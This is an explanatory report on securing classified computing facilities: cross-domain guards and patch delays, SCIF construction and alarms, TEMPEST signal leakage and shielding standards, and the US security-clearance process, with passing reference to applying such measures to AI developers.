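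Most public information about the technical content of the Raise the Bar rules comes from companies that sell the equipment. Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* describes support for two independent filters for each type of data as part of a newer design method. As with two layers of encryption, the benefit depends on the filters not sharing a flaw. In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, Owl Cyber Defense expects the rules to make designs more complex, affect costs and drive some vendors from the market.

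To save money, the Pentagon is pressing its offices to replace local guards with central services that many users share. Centralizing concentrates expertise and makes patching easier, but a guard that connects many networks is a more valuable target. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that a shared service can have more points of attack and can make it harder to keep different data flows separate.

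### The wait for patches

These checks delay the patches that keep a network's software secure. An internet-connected computer can install a patch within hours of its release, but for an isolated one, somebody has to fetch the patch, check it, carry it across and often test it before installing it.

Public evidence that the transfer process is cumbersome is better than public evidence of how many days it adds. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, writes that transfers between unclassified and classified systems had for years often required staff to burn CDs by hand. DISA has now approved a cross-domain solution from AWS for its software developers. Smith (2025), in *New DISA System Secures Cross-Domain Data Transfer*, reports that it connects an unclassified IL5 environment to a classified IL6 one.

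Defenders of isolation reply that a flaw matters less on a machine that attackers can hardly reach. Similarly, the Australian Cyber Security Centre says removable media give an attacker less opportunity than a permanent link because they connect two networks only briefly. As a hypothetical example, if a connected machine gets its patches in two days and an isolated one in 60, the isolated machine is vulnerable for 30 times as long. It is still safer from those flaws if attackers reach it less than one-thirtieth as often.

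That condition is hardest to meet against a state, which may already have an agent or an infected drive inside the network. Publishing a patch also helps such an attacker, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Once inside, the attacker may find the same unpatched flaw on every neighbouring machine.

A guard can shorten the wait, but it adds a permanent connection and must itself be kept patched. Screening is still necessary, because without it a corrupted update would arrive as quickly as a legitimate one. Thiergart and colleagues accept a similar delay for AI developers, whose outside data would wait in a staging area for automated checks and human review. Administrators can reduce the risk by patching in order of exposure, starting with the guards and transfer stations that open files from outside.

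## What makes a room secure enough for classified computers?

Anyone who can walk up to a classified computer can bypass the encryptors and filters around it and carry off the drive, so the room has to protect the machine too. *ICD 705*, a 2010 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allows people to process, store, use or discuss compartmented intelligence only in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Builders get the details from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). Version 1.5.1 was still in force in mid-2026, although a successor was forthcoming.

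Most of these rooms look like ordinary offices and laboratories, but with heavy doors, unusual locks and no phones. According to Fisher's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), American private companies have more than ten thousand secure areas, including rooms less strict than SCIFs.

### Six sides and the holes in them

The specification uses the term "security in depth" for layers of protection outside the room that make it more likely that somebody will notice an intruder before he reaches the SCIF. One layer is enough, such as a military base with its own response force, a building with controlled entrances, a ring of alarmed offices, or a fenced compound with a guarded gate. Security in depth is compulsory abroad. Inside the United States it is optional, but it can allow the owner to build a lighter wall and use guards who respond more slowly.

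The SCIF's own perimeter includes the floor and ceiling, which must resist force and sound as well as the walls do. Builders finish and paint each wall from the true floor to the true ceiling. An ordinary office partition often stops at the suspended ceiling, where an intruder could lift a tile and climb over.

The standard wall has one layer of plasterboard on the outside and two on the inside, each 1.6 centimetres thick, with sound-absorbing filling between the studs. A determined person could kick through it. Where the room needs more protection, builders add plywood or steel mesh fixed to the studs every 15 centimetres. A vault has reinforced concrete walls 20 centimetres thick or, if the building cannot support them, walls of welded steel plate.

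Most of the remaining rules concern openings:

- Doors. Only one door may serve as the main entrance. It has a high-security combination lock for when the room is empty and a separate access control device for the working day. Emergency exits have no handle or keyhole outside and sound an alarm whenever they open. All doors close by themselves, and nobody can lift one off by removing its hinge pins from outside.
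- Windows. Designers should avoid them, especially on the ground floor. Any window must stay shut and block both sight and sound. Within about 5.5 metres of the ground or a platform, it also needs an alarm and protection against forced entry.
- Ducts and pipes. A duct opening of more than 620 square centimetres, almost exactly the area of a sheet of A4 paper, needs steel bars or a grille unless it is less than 15 centimetres across in one direction. An access port lets inspectors check that the bars are still there. Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building should not pass through the SCIF at all, and electricity should enter at a single point.

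Computers make the last group harder to manage, because a server room needs far more cooling than an office and so tends to have more and larger openings.

### What a listener in the corridor hears

Secure rooms have sound rules because people talk about classified information in them as well as typing it. Acoustic engineers rate a partition by its sound transmission class (STC), which is roughly the number of decibels by which it weakens speech. Each reduction of 10 decibels cuts the sound's power to a tenth.

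| Rating | Minimum STC | Share of sound power that gets through | What a person outside hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound Group 3 | 45 | about 1 part in 32,000 | Loud speech faintly, but no intelligible words |
| Sound Group 4 | 50 | 1 part in 100,000 | A radio at full volume faintly or not at all |

Group 3 is the normal standard for the perimeter. Group 4 is for rooms where several people hold discussions or where sound is amplified, as in video conferences.

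Small gaps undo much of this. Take a wall of 30 square metres that just meets Group 3, with a gap of 3 millimetres under a door one metre wide. The gap is only one ten-thousandth of the wall's area, but nearly all the sound that strikes it goes through. The total share that escapes is about

1/32,000 + 1/10,000 ≈ 1/7,600,

which corresponds to 39 decibels instead of 45. Four times as much sound power now reaches the corridor. Builders therefore lay the wall's metal track in a bead of sealant, stagger the joints between layers of plasterboard and line the ducts. The ratings assume an unaided ear, so a spy who presses a contact microphone to the wall may do better.

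The accrediting official can declare a server room a non-discussion area if nobody holds classified conversations there, and its doors then don't have to meet the acoustic requirement.

### Alarms that report their own failure

An intrusion detection system must protect the SCIF whenever it is empty. Each perimeter door has a tamper-resistant switch, and motion sensors cover the doors and any other part of the room that an intruder could reasonably reach. The control unit sits inside the SCIF and sends its signal to the monitoring station over an encrypted line, so that an intruder cannot tap into the line and fake an all-clear signal.

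The designers assumed that an intruder would first try to disable the alarm system. A failed sensor counts as an alarm until somebody investigates it. The alarm may not reset itself. A person with access to compartmented intelligence has to inspect the room and find the cause. If the whole system stops working, cleared staff must stay in the room or guards must watch the perimeter continuously until it is repaired. Guards respond more slowly when false alarms are frequent, so more than one false alarm in 30 days on any section of the system triggers a technical investigation.

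### Five minutes or fifteen

The required speed of the guards' response depends on whether classified material is locked away overnight. In closed storage, staff lock everything in approved safes before they leave, while in open storage, material may stay on desks and in machines. Rooms with computers that run all night usually use open storage, because staff can't lock away a rack of working servers unless the rack is itself an approved security cabinet.

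| Storage in the United States | Suggested wall | Guards respond within |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Standard | 15 minutes |
| Open, with an outer layer of security | Standard | 15 minutes |
| Open, without an outer layer | Mesh or plywood | 5 minutes |

None of these walls has to be impassable. A barrier buys time, and the guards interrupt a theft if

response time < time the intruder still needs when the alarm sounds.

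Delay before the alarm is therefore worth little. A burglar might need five minutes to cut through a reinforced wall, four to pull the drives and two to get away. If the only sensors are inside the room, the alarm sounds once he is through the wall, which leaves the guards six minutes. They would just catch him if they took five minutes to respond, but 15 would be far too long. The mesh in the wall gives them no extra time unless somebody hears the cutting.

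If the same drives are behind a plain wall, deep inside a building with its own alarms, the intruder trips the first alarm at the entrance. He then needs six minutes to reach the room, one to break in, four to take the drives and six to get out. That gives the guards 17 minutes, so a 15-minute response is enough. These times are invented, and the rule does not guarantee that 15 minutes will be enough. A fence with a controlled gate also counts as an outer layer, and if it raises no alarm, the guards may arrive too late.

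Guards who arrive too late to stop a theft are still useful against espionage. A foreign intelligence service gains most from copied information when nobody knows it was copied. After an alarm, the owner can work out which keys to replace and which operations to call off.

### Who accredits the room

An accrediting official at the intelligence agency responsible for the room decides whether it is secure enough. The official is supposed to be involved before anybody draws a plan. A site security manager writes a construction security plan, which the official must approve before the owner awards a building contract. A TEMPEST specialist checks the design for ways that signals could leak. During construction, the manager inspects the site and reports any departure from the plan within three business days. When the work is finished, the official reviews the room's construction and its paperwork,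 which includes the alarm test results and a checklist detailed enough to record how the builders fastened the mesh. Factory-built SCIFs are not exempt, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns buyers that manufacturers' claims of compliance may be inaccurate.

The official can adapt the rules to the risk. If a standard design does not fit the building, the official may accept another method that gives at least equal protection, though some items, such as the combination lock, have no substitute. Going below or above the standard requires a waiver from the head of the agency or a delegate. Requiring a waiver to exceed the standard discourages officials from demanding extra security at someone else's expense.

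Location changes the requirements most. The official considers who occupies the neighbouring offices and whether a hostile country has a diplomatic mission nearby. Abroad, the State Department's classified threat ratings set the construction category. Where the technical threat is high or critical, open storage is allowed only if the agency head certifies that the mission needs it. Only Americans with clearances (Secret or Top Secret, depending on the country) may close up the walls, because a microphone behind finished plaster is very hard to find. By contrast, a SCIF aboard an aircraft has no special construction standard and depends on cleared people controlling access to the plane.

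Inside an accredited SCIF, officials can mark off compartmented areas for people with a particular approval. The simplest kind may be a few workstations with privacy screens. An area where people discuss compartmented material needs sound insulation, and one that stores it must admit only people with the approval and visitors under constant watch. These areas have no separate alarms because the SCIF already has them.

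### One text, many readings

Uniform rules were meant to let agencies share rooms. The 2010 standards, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010), required every intelligence agency to accept any SCIF that another agency had accredited. Waivers complicate this because an official who requests one must also recommend whether other agencies should use the room, according to ODNI's 2010 text of the directive.

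Contractors describe a less cooperative system. In the transcript of NISPPAC (2026), a federal advisory committee on industrial security, their representative complains of inconsistent reciprocity and of government customers who interpret the requirements differently. In *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, Spangler and Adler, who both worked in government security, blame the agencies' distrust of one another. They object that a second agency must ask the first for permission to use a room that the contractor built and usually owns. They also think officials treat the specification as a checklist and correct every weakness without asking whether an adversary has the means, motive and opportunity to exploit it.

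Their two remedies conflict, because more judgement about each site makes automatic acceptance by everyone else harder. An agency can most easily accept a room it has never seen if the agency that approved it used the same checklist. If the first official left out a measure because the local risk looked low, the second has to trust that assessment, even though the second may be guarding something more valuable. The specification allows such differences, since its wall designs are only "suggested" and several measures apply when a specialist recommends them. Officials' incentives probably matter too, because approving a room that later leaks could end a career, while the contractor, and then the taxpayer, pays for an extra layer.

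### Money and months

Public cost figures are rough. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, from the trade press, gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, so a room of 10,000 square feet (about 930 square metres) would cost $3.5 million to $10 million. Fisher's estimate of several times the cost of ordinary office space is compatible with that range. Spangler and Adler suggest that security improvements across all the agencies would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and perhaps billions, but they give no method. An intelligence bill reported in the U.S. Senate contains a section on estimating the cost of complying with the directive.

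Time may be the tighter constraint. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from a property firm that advises contractors, puts planning, construction and accreditation together at 12 to 24 months or longer. Contractors told NISPPAC in March 2026 that accreditation alone was taking 12 to 18 months. Both figures can be right because accreditation starts before construction and overlaps with it.

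Some of the delay comes from materials. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, expected long waits for vault doors, special seals and foil barriers. Staff are also in short supply, and in the NISPPAC (2024) minutes an industry representative doubted that the government could fill its TEMPEST posts. Renovation is a further problem because few companies have a spare accredited room to use during the work.

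### Radio shielding is not standard

Under Version 1.5.1, builders install radio shielding in a SCIF only when the TEMPEST specialist calls for it. This can happen if the room contains electronic equipment whose signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area that the owner can inspect. A large, well-guarded site may therefore have SCIFs with no shielding. Fisher describes the finished room as essentially a "Faraday cage", an enclosure of conducting material that blocks radio waves, but Version 1.5.1 doesn't require every SCIF to be one.

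It is unclear whether this has changed. In October 2025 the lawyers Stolley and colleagues told landlords that an update earlier that year had made shielding compulsory in walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs would need rebuilding. Fisher describes a January 2025 memorandum that gave every SCIF until the end of 2028 to meet the directive's requirements. But in March 2026 the contractors on NISPPAC were still waiting for the revised physical standard. Cushman & Wakefield then reported that the government had withdrawn the demand for compliance plans on 4 May, leaving version 1.5.1 in force until a revision appears.

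The 2026 accounts are consistent with each other and make it unlikely that a general shielding requirement was already binding in 2025. Contractors were probably preparing for one. Some had reason to prepare, because agencies had begun to re-examine rooms they had accredited years before. INSA, an association of intelligence contractors, complained that the agencies had not clearly explained the new requirements and that companies bore significant costs.

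Contractors also question whether the money is well spent. Their representative at the March meeting suspected that security chiefs with an extra million dollars would spend it on insider threats, cyber defence and supplier security before TEMPEST. He added that the government's draft tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to rate every risk as high, which would make it useless for setting priorities. Contractors have a financial interest in the question because they pay for the work up front, and they do not see all the classified threat reporting. Withdrawing the deadline did not settle the argument, because individual programmes can still ask for shielding. Accreditation alone therefore does not show whether a room blocks radio signals. To find out, an inspector has to consult the room's TEMPEST review or measure how well its walls block them.

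## How do computers leak signals, and what does shielding do about it?

A changing electric current sends out radio waves. Digital equipment represents ones and zeros by switching voltages, so its currents change constantly, and the faint waves it gives off vary with the data. An eavesdropper can pick up these waves without help from anyone inside the building and without leaving a trace.

The signals also travel along metal. In old rotor cipher machines, the voltage on the power line fluctuated with the number of rotors moving. The changing field around a red cable induces a weaker copy of its signal in a black cable beside it. A water pipe can also carry a signal out of the building. For machines of half a century ago, NSA's *TEMPEST*, a declassified history of the problem, gives ranges of half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along conductors.

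### A spike on an oscilloscope

Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, attributes the history to Jeffrey Friedman, who published it in an NSA journal in 1972. It starts in the Second World War, when the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype messages with a mixing device from Bell Telephone. A Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked each time the machine advanced. He looked more closely and found he could read the message from the spikes. Each character set five relays, and Crypto Museum explains that they did not switch at quite the same moment, so an observer could tell the characters apart.

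The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anybody could recover text from leaked signals outside a laboratory. So Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 24 metres from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded its signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75 per cent of the text.

Bell then built a quieter version of the machine, but the Signal Corps refused it because its casing trapped heat and made the controls hard to reach. Commanders were told only to control an area about 30 metres across. After the war the people who knew about the problem dispersed, and the CIA had to rediscover it in 1951, when it read plain text from a signal line a quarter of a mile away. The next rule gave intelligence sites three options: control 200 feet (61 metres) in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once so that their signals would mask one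 another, or get a waiver. Friedman admits the 200 feet was arbitrary, chosen as the largest zone most stations could reasonably keep.

Every cipher machine the government tested in those years radiated. Engineers made the relays fire together so that each character produced one spike, but the height of the spike still varied with the character. They even tried hydraulics. An ordinary microphone in the room could also pick up enough machine noise to reveal the text, and acoustic tiles made eavesdropping easier by removing echoes.

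Friedman's evidence that other countries exploited such leaks is suggestive, but it doesn't show that anyone read a message. In 1954 the Soviet Union published interference limits that were much stricter for teletypes than for industrial motors, although teletypes produced less interference. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found a concealed antenna across the street from his cipher centre, and it vanished before anyone could examine it. Two years later, searchers found a metal grid with no obvious innocent use buried in the ceiling above the communications area of the American embassy in Moscow.

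### Screens and cables

Signal leakage from computers stayed mostly secret until 1985, when Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company's laboratory, published a demonstration of it using computer displays. A cathode-ray screen draws its picture line by line, as a television does, and some of its stray signal falls within the television band. Van Eck picked up this signal with an ordinary television set, adding only a small circuit to supply the timing pulses that mark where each line begins. He estimated that reception was possible from hundreds of metres away.

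Displays are unusually good targets because they redraw the same image many times. A screen that shows one page for ten seconds at 60 frames a second sends out 600 copies of it. An eavesdropper can average these copies, which cancels most of the random noise and leaves the picture unchanged. This improves the ratio of signal power to noise power by a factor of 600.

Flat screens leak too, even without an electron beam, because the cable that feeds them carries the same repeating picture. In 2004 Markus Kuhn of Cambridge University showed he could read text from a laptop about 10 metres away, with two other offices in between, using a directional antenna and a specialised wideband receiver. The equipment has become cheaper since. In 2024 researchers in Uruguay used a software radio to pick up the signal from an HDMI cable and a neural network to clean up the text. This cut the share of wrong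 characters by more than 60 percentage points compared with earlier public software.

The problem extends beyond displays and governments. *Soft Tempest* mentions banks' concern about cash machines and notes that stray signals from a common type of serial cable are easy to monitor. An attacker can also aim a microwave beam at some equipment and study the signal that returns, instead of relying on what the equipment emits by itself.

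### Counting in decibels

Engineers measure a shield by comparing the signal at a receiver without it and with it. The attenuation in decibels is

A = 10 log<sub>10</sub>(P<sub>without</sub> / P<sub>with</sub>) = 20 log<sub>10</sub>(E<sub>without</sub> / E<sub>with</sub>),

where P is power and E is field strength. The two forms agree because power is proportional to the square of the field. An attenuation of 100 dB therefore cuts power by a factor of 10<sup>10</sup> and field strength by 10<sup>5</sup>.

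In free space, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a shield that attenuates the signal by A dB has the same effect as moving the receiver 10<sup>A/20</sup> times further away. With 100 dB of shielding, a receiver 10 metres away picks up the same signal as it would 1,000 kilometres from the unshielded machine. The last column below shows how close an eavesdropper would have to be to read a shielded machine that he could read from 800 metres (roughly Friedman's half mile) without the shield.

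| Attenuation | Share of power that gets through | A receiver at 10 m gets what it would get unshielded at | 800 m range shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1 in 100 | 100 m | 80 m |
| 40 dB | 1 in 10,000 | 1 km | 8 m |
| 60 dB | 1 in a million | 10 km | 80 cm |
| 100 dB | 1 in 10 billion | 1,000 km | 8 mm |

The rule holds only in the far field, which at 10 metres means frequencies above about 5 MHz. Closer to the source, fields weaken faster with distance, so the smallest ranges in the table are only illustrative. An owner who controls 10 metres around the room needs only 40 dB of shielding to stop an eavesdropper outside that area from picking up this machine's signals. The remaining 60 dB are a margin against better receivers and faults in the shield.

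### Quieter equipment and more space

The easiest way to block a signal is to keep the machine from emitting it. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on the history of cryptology, a US Navy laboratory made the first major breakthrough in 1956 by running the critical parts at much lower voltage and replacing relays with transistors. Lowering the voltage from 120 volts to 2 cuts the emitted field by a factor of about 60, or 36 dB, if nothing else changes.

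Modern TEMPEST equipment must pass laboratory tests of its emissions. The American test standard, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, dates from 1992. NATO has three grades of equipment, which assume an eavesdropper at about 1 metre, 20 metres or 100 metres. A buyer can therefore use an ordinary machine in the middle of a large base and save the grade with the lowest emissions for an embassy with a shared wall. Glass fibre also helps, because it carries light and does not radiate as copper cable does.

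A government employee called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority reviews a SCIF's design and matches the equipment to the site. According to *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Lynch and Heup, 2024), a briefing for Navy builders, the site's security manager supplies a checklist about the room, and the authority then records in a review which countermeasures the project needs, if any. Distance counts as protection only where guards could find and remove an eavesdropper.

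Separating red and black equipment matters most where a red cable would run near a radio transmitter. The transmitter's powerful signal can carry the cable's readable text, and according to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, an eavesdropper could then recover it tens or hundreds of miles away. Ordinary telephone and alarm wires are a less dramatic but much more common route for leaks.

Two cables leak more signal into each other the longer they run in parallel and the closer together they are. Installers therefore run red and black lines along separate routes, a minimum distance apart, and cross them at right angles where they have to meet. They also put filters on black lines that leave the area and remove dead cables, since an unused wire still conducts. These rules cost little to follow in a new building, but in an old one the main difficulty may be finding out where all the wires go.

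### Inside a metal box

A shielded room is a closed metal box. An electromagnetic wave that strikes the wall drives currents in the metal, and these produce a field that largely cancels the wave on the other side. But the room needs a door and openings for air, light and power, and signals can leak through these unless they are treated too.

A power filter passes the slow alternation of the mains and blocks faster signals. Air enters through waveguide vents, which are honeycomb panels of narrow metal tubes. A signal whose wavelength is more than about 1.7 times a round tube's diameter fades along the tube, losing up to 32 dB for every diameter of length. At 10 GHz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, so a tube 5 millimetres wide and 2 centimetres long weakens the signal by about 120 dB. A panel with thousands of tubes leaks more than a single tube, so designers make the tubes longer to compensate.

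A metal wire run through such a tube ruins its shielding, because the wire and tube together form a cable that carries waves of any length. Glass fibre can go through safely.

The usual American benchmark for such rooms is NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which everybody cites by its number, 94-106. Krieger Specialty Products' *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide from a maker of shielded doors, tabulates the attenuation it requires, along with an older NSA standard for rooms lined with foil:

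| Field | Frequency | NSA 94-106 | Foil standard (73-2A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1 kHz | 20 dB | 10 dB |
| Magnetic | 10 kHz | 56 dB | 20 dB |
| Magnetic | 100 kHz | 90 dB | 30 dB |
| Magnetic | 1 MHz | 100 dB | 40 dB |
| Electric | 1 kHz | 70 dB | none given |
| Electric | 10 kHz to 10 MHz | 100 dB | 50 dB |
| Plane wave | 100 MHz to 1 GHz | 100 dB | 50 dB |
| Plane wave | 10 GHz | 100 dB | none given |

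Close to a source, the magnetic and electric parts of the field behave differently, so they need separate tests. Farther away, they travel together as a plane wave, which is ordinary radio.

In NSA 94-106, the requirement for 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz applies to the power filters, not the room. The room must provide 100 dB from 1 MHz upwards, but its magnetic requirement at 1 kHz is 20 dB. Summarising the whole specification as 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz therefore overstates that magnetic requirement by 80 dB, a factor of 10,000 in field strength.

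The lower figures reflect how deeply low-frequency magnetic fields penetrate metal. A 1 kHz field travels about 2 millimetres into copper before it falls to about a third of its strength, while a 1 MHz field travels less than a tenth of a millimetre. Stopping the low-frequency field takes thick steel, but an eavesdropper also gains less from it, because such a slow signal carries little data and the magnetic field near a small source weakens with the cube of the distance. The exact requirement affects the price of a shield, and Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft leaves open whether AI racks would have to meet the full specification or a reduced one.

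### Foil behind the plasterboard

SCIFs that need shielding often get a much lighter form of it. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published in In Compliance Magazine, describes the standard detail as a layer of foil between two layers of plasterboard, turned over by 15 to 20 centimetres at the floor and ceiling. The SCIF rules set no attenuation figure for it and do not require foil across the whole floor and ceiling unless the TEMPEST authority asks for it. The screws holding the second layer of plasterboard also pierce the foil.

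A sequel, In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, compares measurements from two finished shields. One met NSA 94-106, and the other had foil walls with several improvements, including shielded doors, filters and waveguides. At roughly matching radio frequencies, the foil room's shielding was weaker by at least 55 dB on average and by as much as 80 dB. The comparison is limited because it covers only two buildings, and the foil room had windows and a target of just 10 to 30 dB. But workers had not yet put up the foil room's last layer of plasterboard, and the screws for that layer would probably have weakened the shielding further.

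If the better room only just met its standard, those differences mean the foil room provides roughly 20 to 45 dB of shielding. That would shrink an eavesdropper's range by a factor of 10 to about 180.

### One bad seal

A gap in a shield matters more for its length than for its width. A common rule of thumb puts the attenuation at a thin slot at

A ≈ 20 log<sub>10</sub>(wavelength / (2 × length of slot)).

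If dirt keeps 1.5 centimetres of a door's metal seal from touching the frame, the resulting slot still provides 40 dB of shielding at 100 MHz, where the wavelength is 3 metres, but only 20 dB at 1 GHz and none at 10 GHz. A wall rated at 100 dB does not reduce the leakage that a receiver held against that part of the frame picks up, even if the gap is too thin to see.

An unfiltered wire can be worse, since it picks up signals inside the room and radiates them outside. In Compliance Magazine found projects that filtered every power line but left some data cables unfiltered because they came up through a concrete floor, although the route makes no difference. The rods that hold up ducts and pipes can pierce a shielded ceiling hundreds or thousands of times, and the plumber who installs them may know nothing about radio. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) recommends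 fitting pipes with a non-conducting section so that the metal does not carry a signal through the wall.

According to In Compliance Magazine, no known door on the market met both the usual SCIF sound rules and the NSA 94-106 shielding specification. Fitting the required lock to a shielded door usually means taking the lock apart, which voids its security rating. Builders work around this by installing two doors, one to block sound and intruders and the other to block radio waves.

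### Testing the shield

Under NSA 94-106, testers put a transmitter inside the room and a receiver outside where possible, which imitates a real leak. For magnetic and electric fields, the antennas face each other through the wall, separated by 61 centimetres plus the wall's thickness. For plane waves, the transmitter stands at least 6 metres back from the wall if there is space, and the receiver can come within about 5 centimetres of it. The testers measure 13 combinations of field type and frequency.

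Testers check the whole door frame, ducts, filters and every accessible joint. Elsewhere they take at least one measurement for every 17 square metres of surface, including the floor and ceiling. The lowest result, rather than the average, becomes the rating for the whole enclosure.

The best time to test a shield is before anyone covers the metal with plasterboard or carpet, while repairs are still easy. But later work can damage a shield that has passed, and doors wear. Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a template for military contracts, includes tests of whether a door sags and whether it closes properly. Its counterpart for bolted rooms, Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Demountable Type* (2011), adds a final in-service test. NSA 94-106 requires a room to hold its rating for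 five years with only routine maintenance. For an existing room, a certificate from opening day is therefore weak evidence of current performance, and Krieger Specialty Products advises measuring again before installing a new door.

### Is it worth the money?

The best-known official criticism of TEMPEST spending came in 1994 from the Joint Security Commission, a panel that advised the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence. It reported that agencies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars within the United States to counter a weakness that adversaries were very unlikely to exploit. The commission wanted domestic countermeasures only in response to specific evidence of a threat.

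That makes sense, because an eavesdropper has to stay close to the building, perhaps for weeks, in a country where the police can arrest him. He gets whatever happens to be on the screen, while a recruited employee can choose which documents to take. The contractors who told the government in March 2026 that they would rather spend money on countering insider threats made much the same point.

US military policy has nevertheless moved toward requiring more shielding. According to Chance, who runs a security consultancy, the Defense Intelligence Agency announced in November 2022 that every SCIF must have shielding on all surfaces. It withdrew the order four days later but told planners to allow for shielding in future rooms. The U.S. Navy's *NAVADMIN 169/23* (2023) goes further, requiring an approved shielding product on the walls, floor, ceiling, windows and doors of every new SCIF, and of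 an existing one when the agency updates its TEMPEST review. Lynch and Heup report that Navy engineers were told in April 2024 to write these countermeasures into the contracts for all current and future projects.

The Navy's stated reason is that technical threats had grown in several categories over the previous five years, but the details are not public. Chance thinks that modern computers leak less than those of the 1980s but that receivers have become far more sensitive. Both claims are plausible, but without measurements nobody outside government can tell which effect is larger. Chance also recalls an accrediting official who praised one room's countermeasures and then told him adversaries had already defeated all of them. She gave no details, and his firm sells advice on building such rooms.

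The lack of well-documented recent thefts by this route makes it hard to justify 100 dB of shielding everywhere, although a successful interception would leave no evidence. Moderate shielding is easier to defend, at least in new buildings, where foil can be installed as the walls are built. DAVIS Construction told clients in August 2025 that new rules required at least 40 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. No published revision of the SCIF specification confirms this, but 40 dB would be a sensible compromise for a room with some controlled space around it. The Navy's message requires a shielding product on every surface but sets no minimum attenuation for the finished room, so a command could pay for foil without finding out how much it blocks.

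A shield has to stop deliberate signals as well as stray emissions. Malware can make a computer radiate signals, and a hidden phone transmits with far more power than any leaking cable. A phone near a mast may keep its connection through 40 dB of shielding, so the security of a lightly shielded room still depends on keeping phones out.

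## Who may enter, and what may they carry?

People who work in a secure room can read what is on its screens, so walls can't protect the information from them. Governments therefore investigate workers before admitting them, limit what each one can do inside, and make them leave their electronics at the door.

An engineer cannot apply by herself for the clearance she needs to look after servers on JWICS, the Top Secret network. An employer with a classified job to fill must sponsor her, and the employer needs its own clearance. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a company can't nominate itself either. A government customer or a cleared contractor has to show that the company needs classified information for a particular contract. A firm without such a contract, including an AI developer, has to vet its staff by other means.

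The engineer fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which asks for about ten years of addresses and jobs, plus details of any foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. Deliberately lying on the form is a crime. A simpler questionnaire is starting to replace the SF-86. The government collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

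Investigators then check her answers. For a Secret clearance they rely mostly on records. For Top Secret they also interview her and talk to people who know her, such as neighbours and former colleagues. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work and also employs the adjudicators who decide the outcome. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) puts the agency's share of federal clearance decisions at 85 per cent.

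The adjudicator weighs the file against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and past handling of secrets. Few facts disqualify anyone automatically. Debt counts against the engineer because somebody desperate for money is easier to bribe, but less so if she disclosed it and is paying it off. Any remaining doubt counts against her. If the adjudicator denies her a clearance, she receives written reasons and can appeal.

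A favourable decision makes her eligible for access. Her agency still has to brief her into each compartment she needs, and she signs another nondisclosure agreement for compartmented material. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph.

After that, continuous vetting begins. Computers keep checking criminal, financial and other records and alert a security officer if they find a problem, such as an arrest. These checks usually don't detect a change of loyalty. Continuous vetting replaces reinvestigations every several years, which DCSA stopped offering, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alert cases awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

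### How long it takes, and how many people pass

The latest official times depend heavily on who is counted:

| What the figure covers | Group that includes Secret | Group that includes Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, across government, fastest 90 per cent of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |
| DCSA investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
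| Whole process, contractors only | 197 days | 243 days |

The contractor figures come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that follows DCSA's briefings to industry. Its *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that military recruits make up a large part of the government-wide figures and change the averages considerably. For a contractor's Top Secret clearance, adjudication takes 126 of the 243 days and the investigation takes 97, so hiring more investigators would not shorten the longest stage.

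Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases also flatters the result. Under that older method, the average Top Secret investigation took 67 days between April and June, against 82 when every case counts. If *T* is the average for the slowest tenth, then

0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × *T* = 82, so *T* ≈ 217 days.

An employer who needs one particular specialist should therefore plan for the possibility of a seven-month investigation, with adjudication still to come.

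These numbers may be unreliable. The council's main report gives 67 days, but its supplement gives 60 for the same quarter and the same kind of case. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, has reported that the timeliness data are not reliable enough for the Director of National Intelligence to oversee the system.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of people start work before the final decision, on a preliminary determination based on the form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. Only about half of the agencies supplied data for that estimate. A preliminary determination lets the engineer start work but does not by itself give her access to JWICS.

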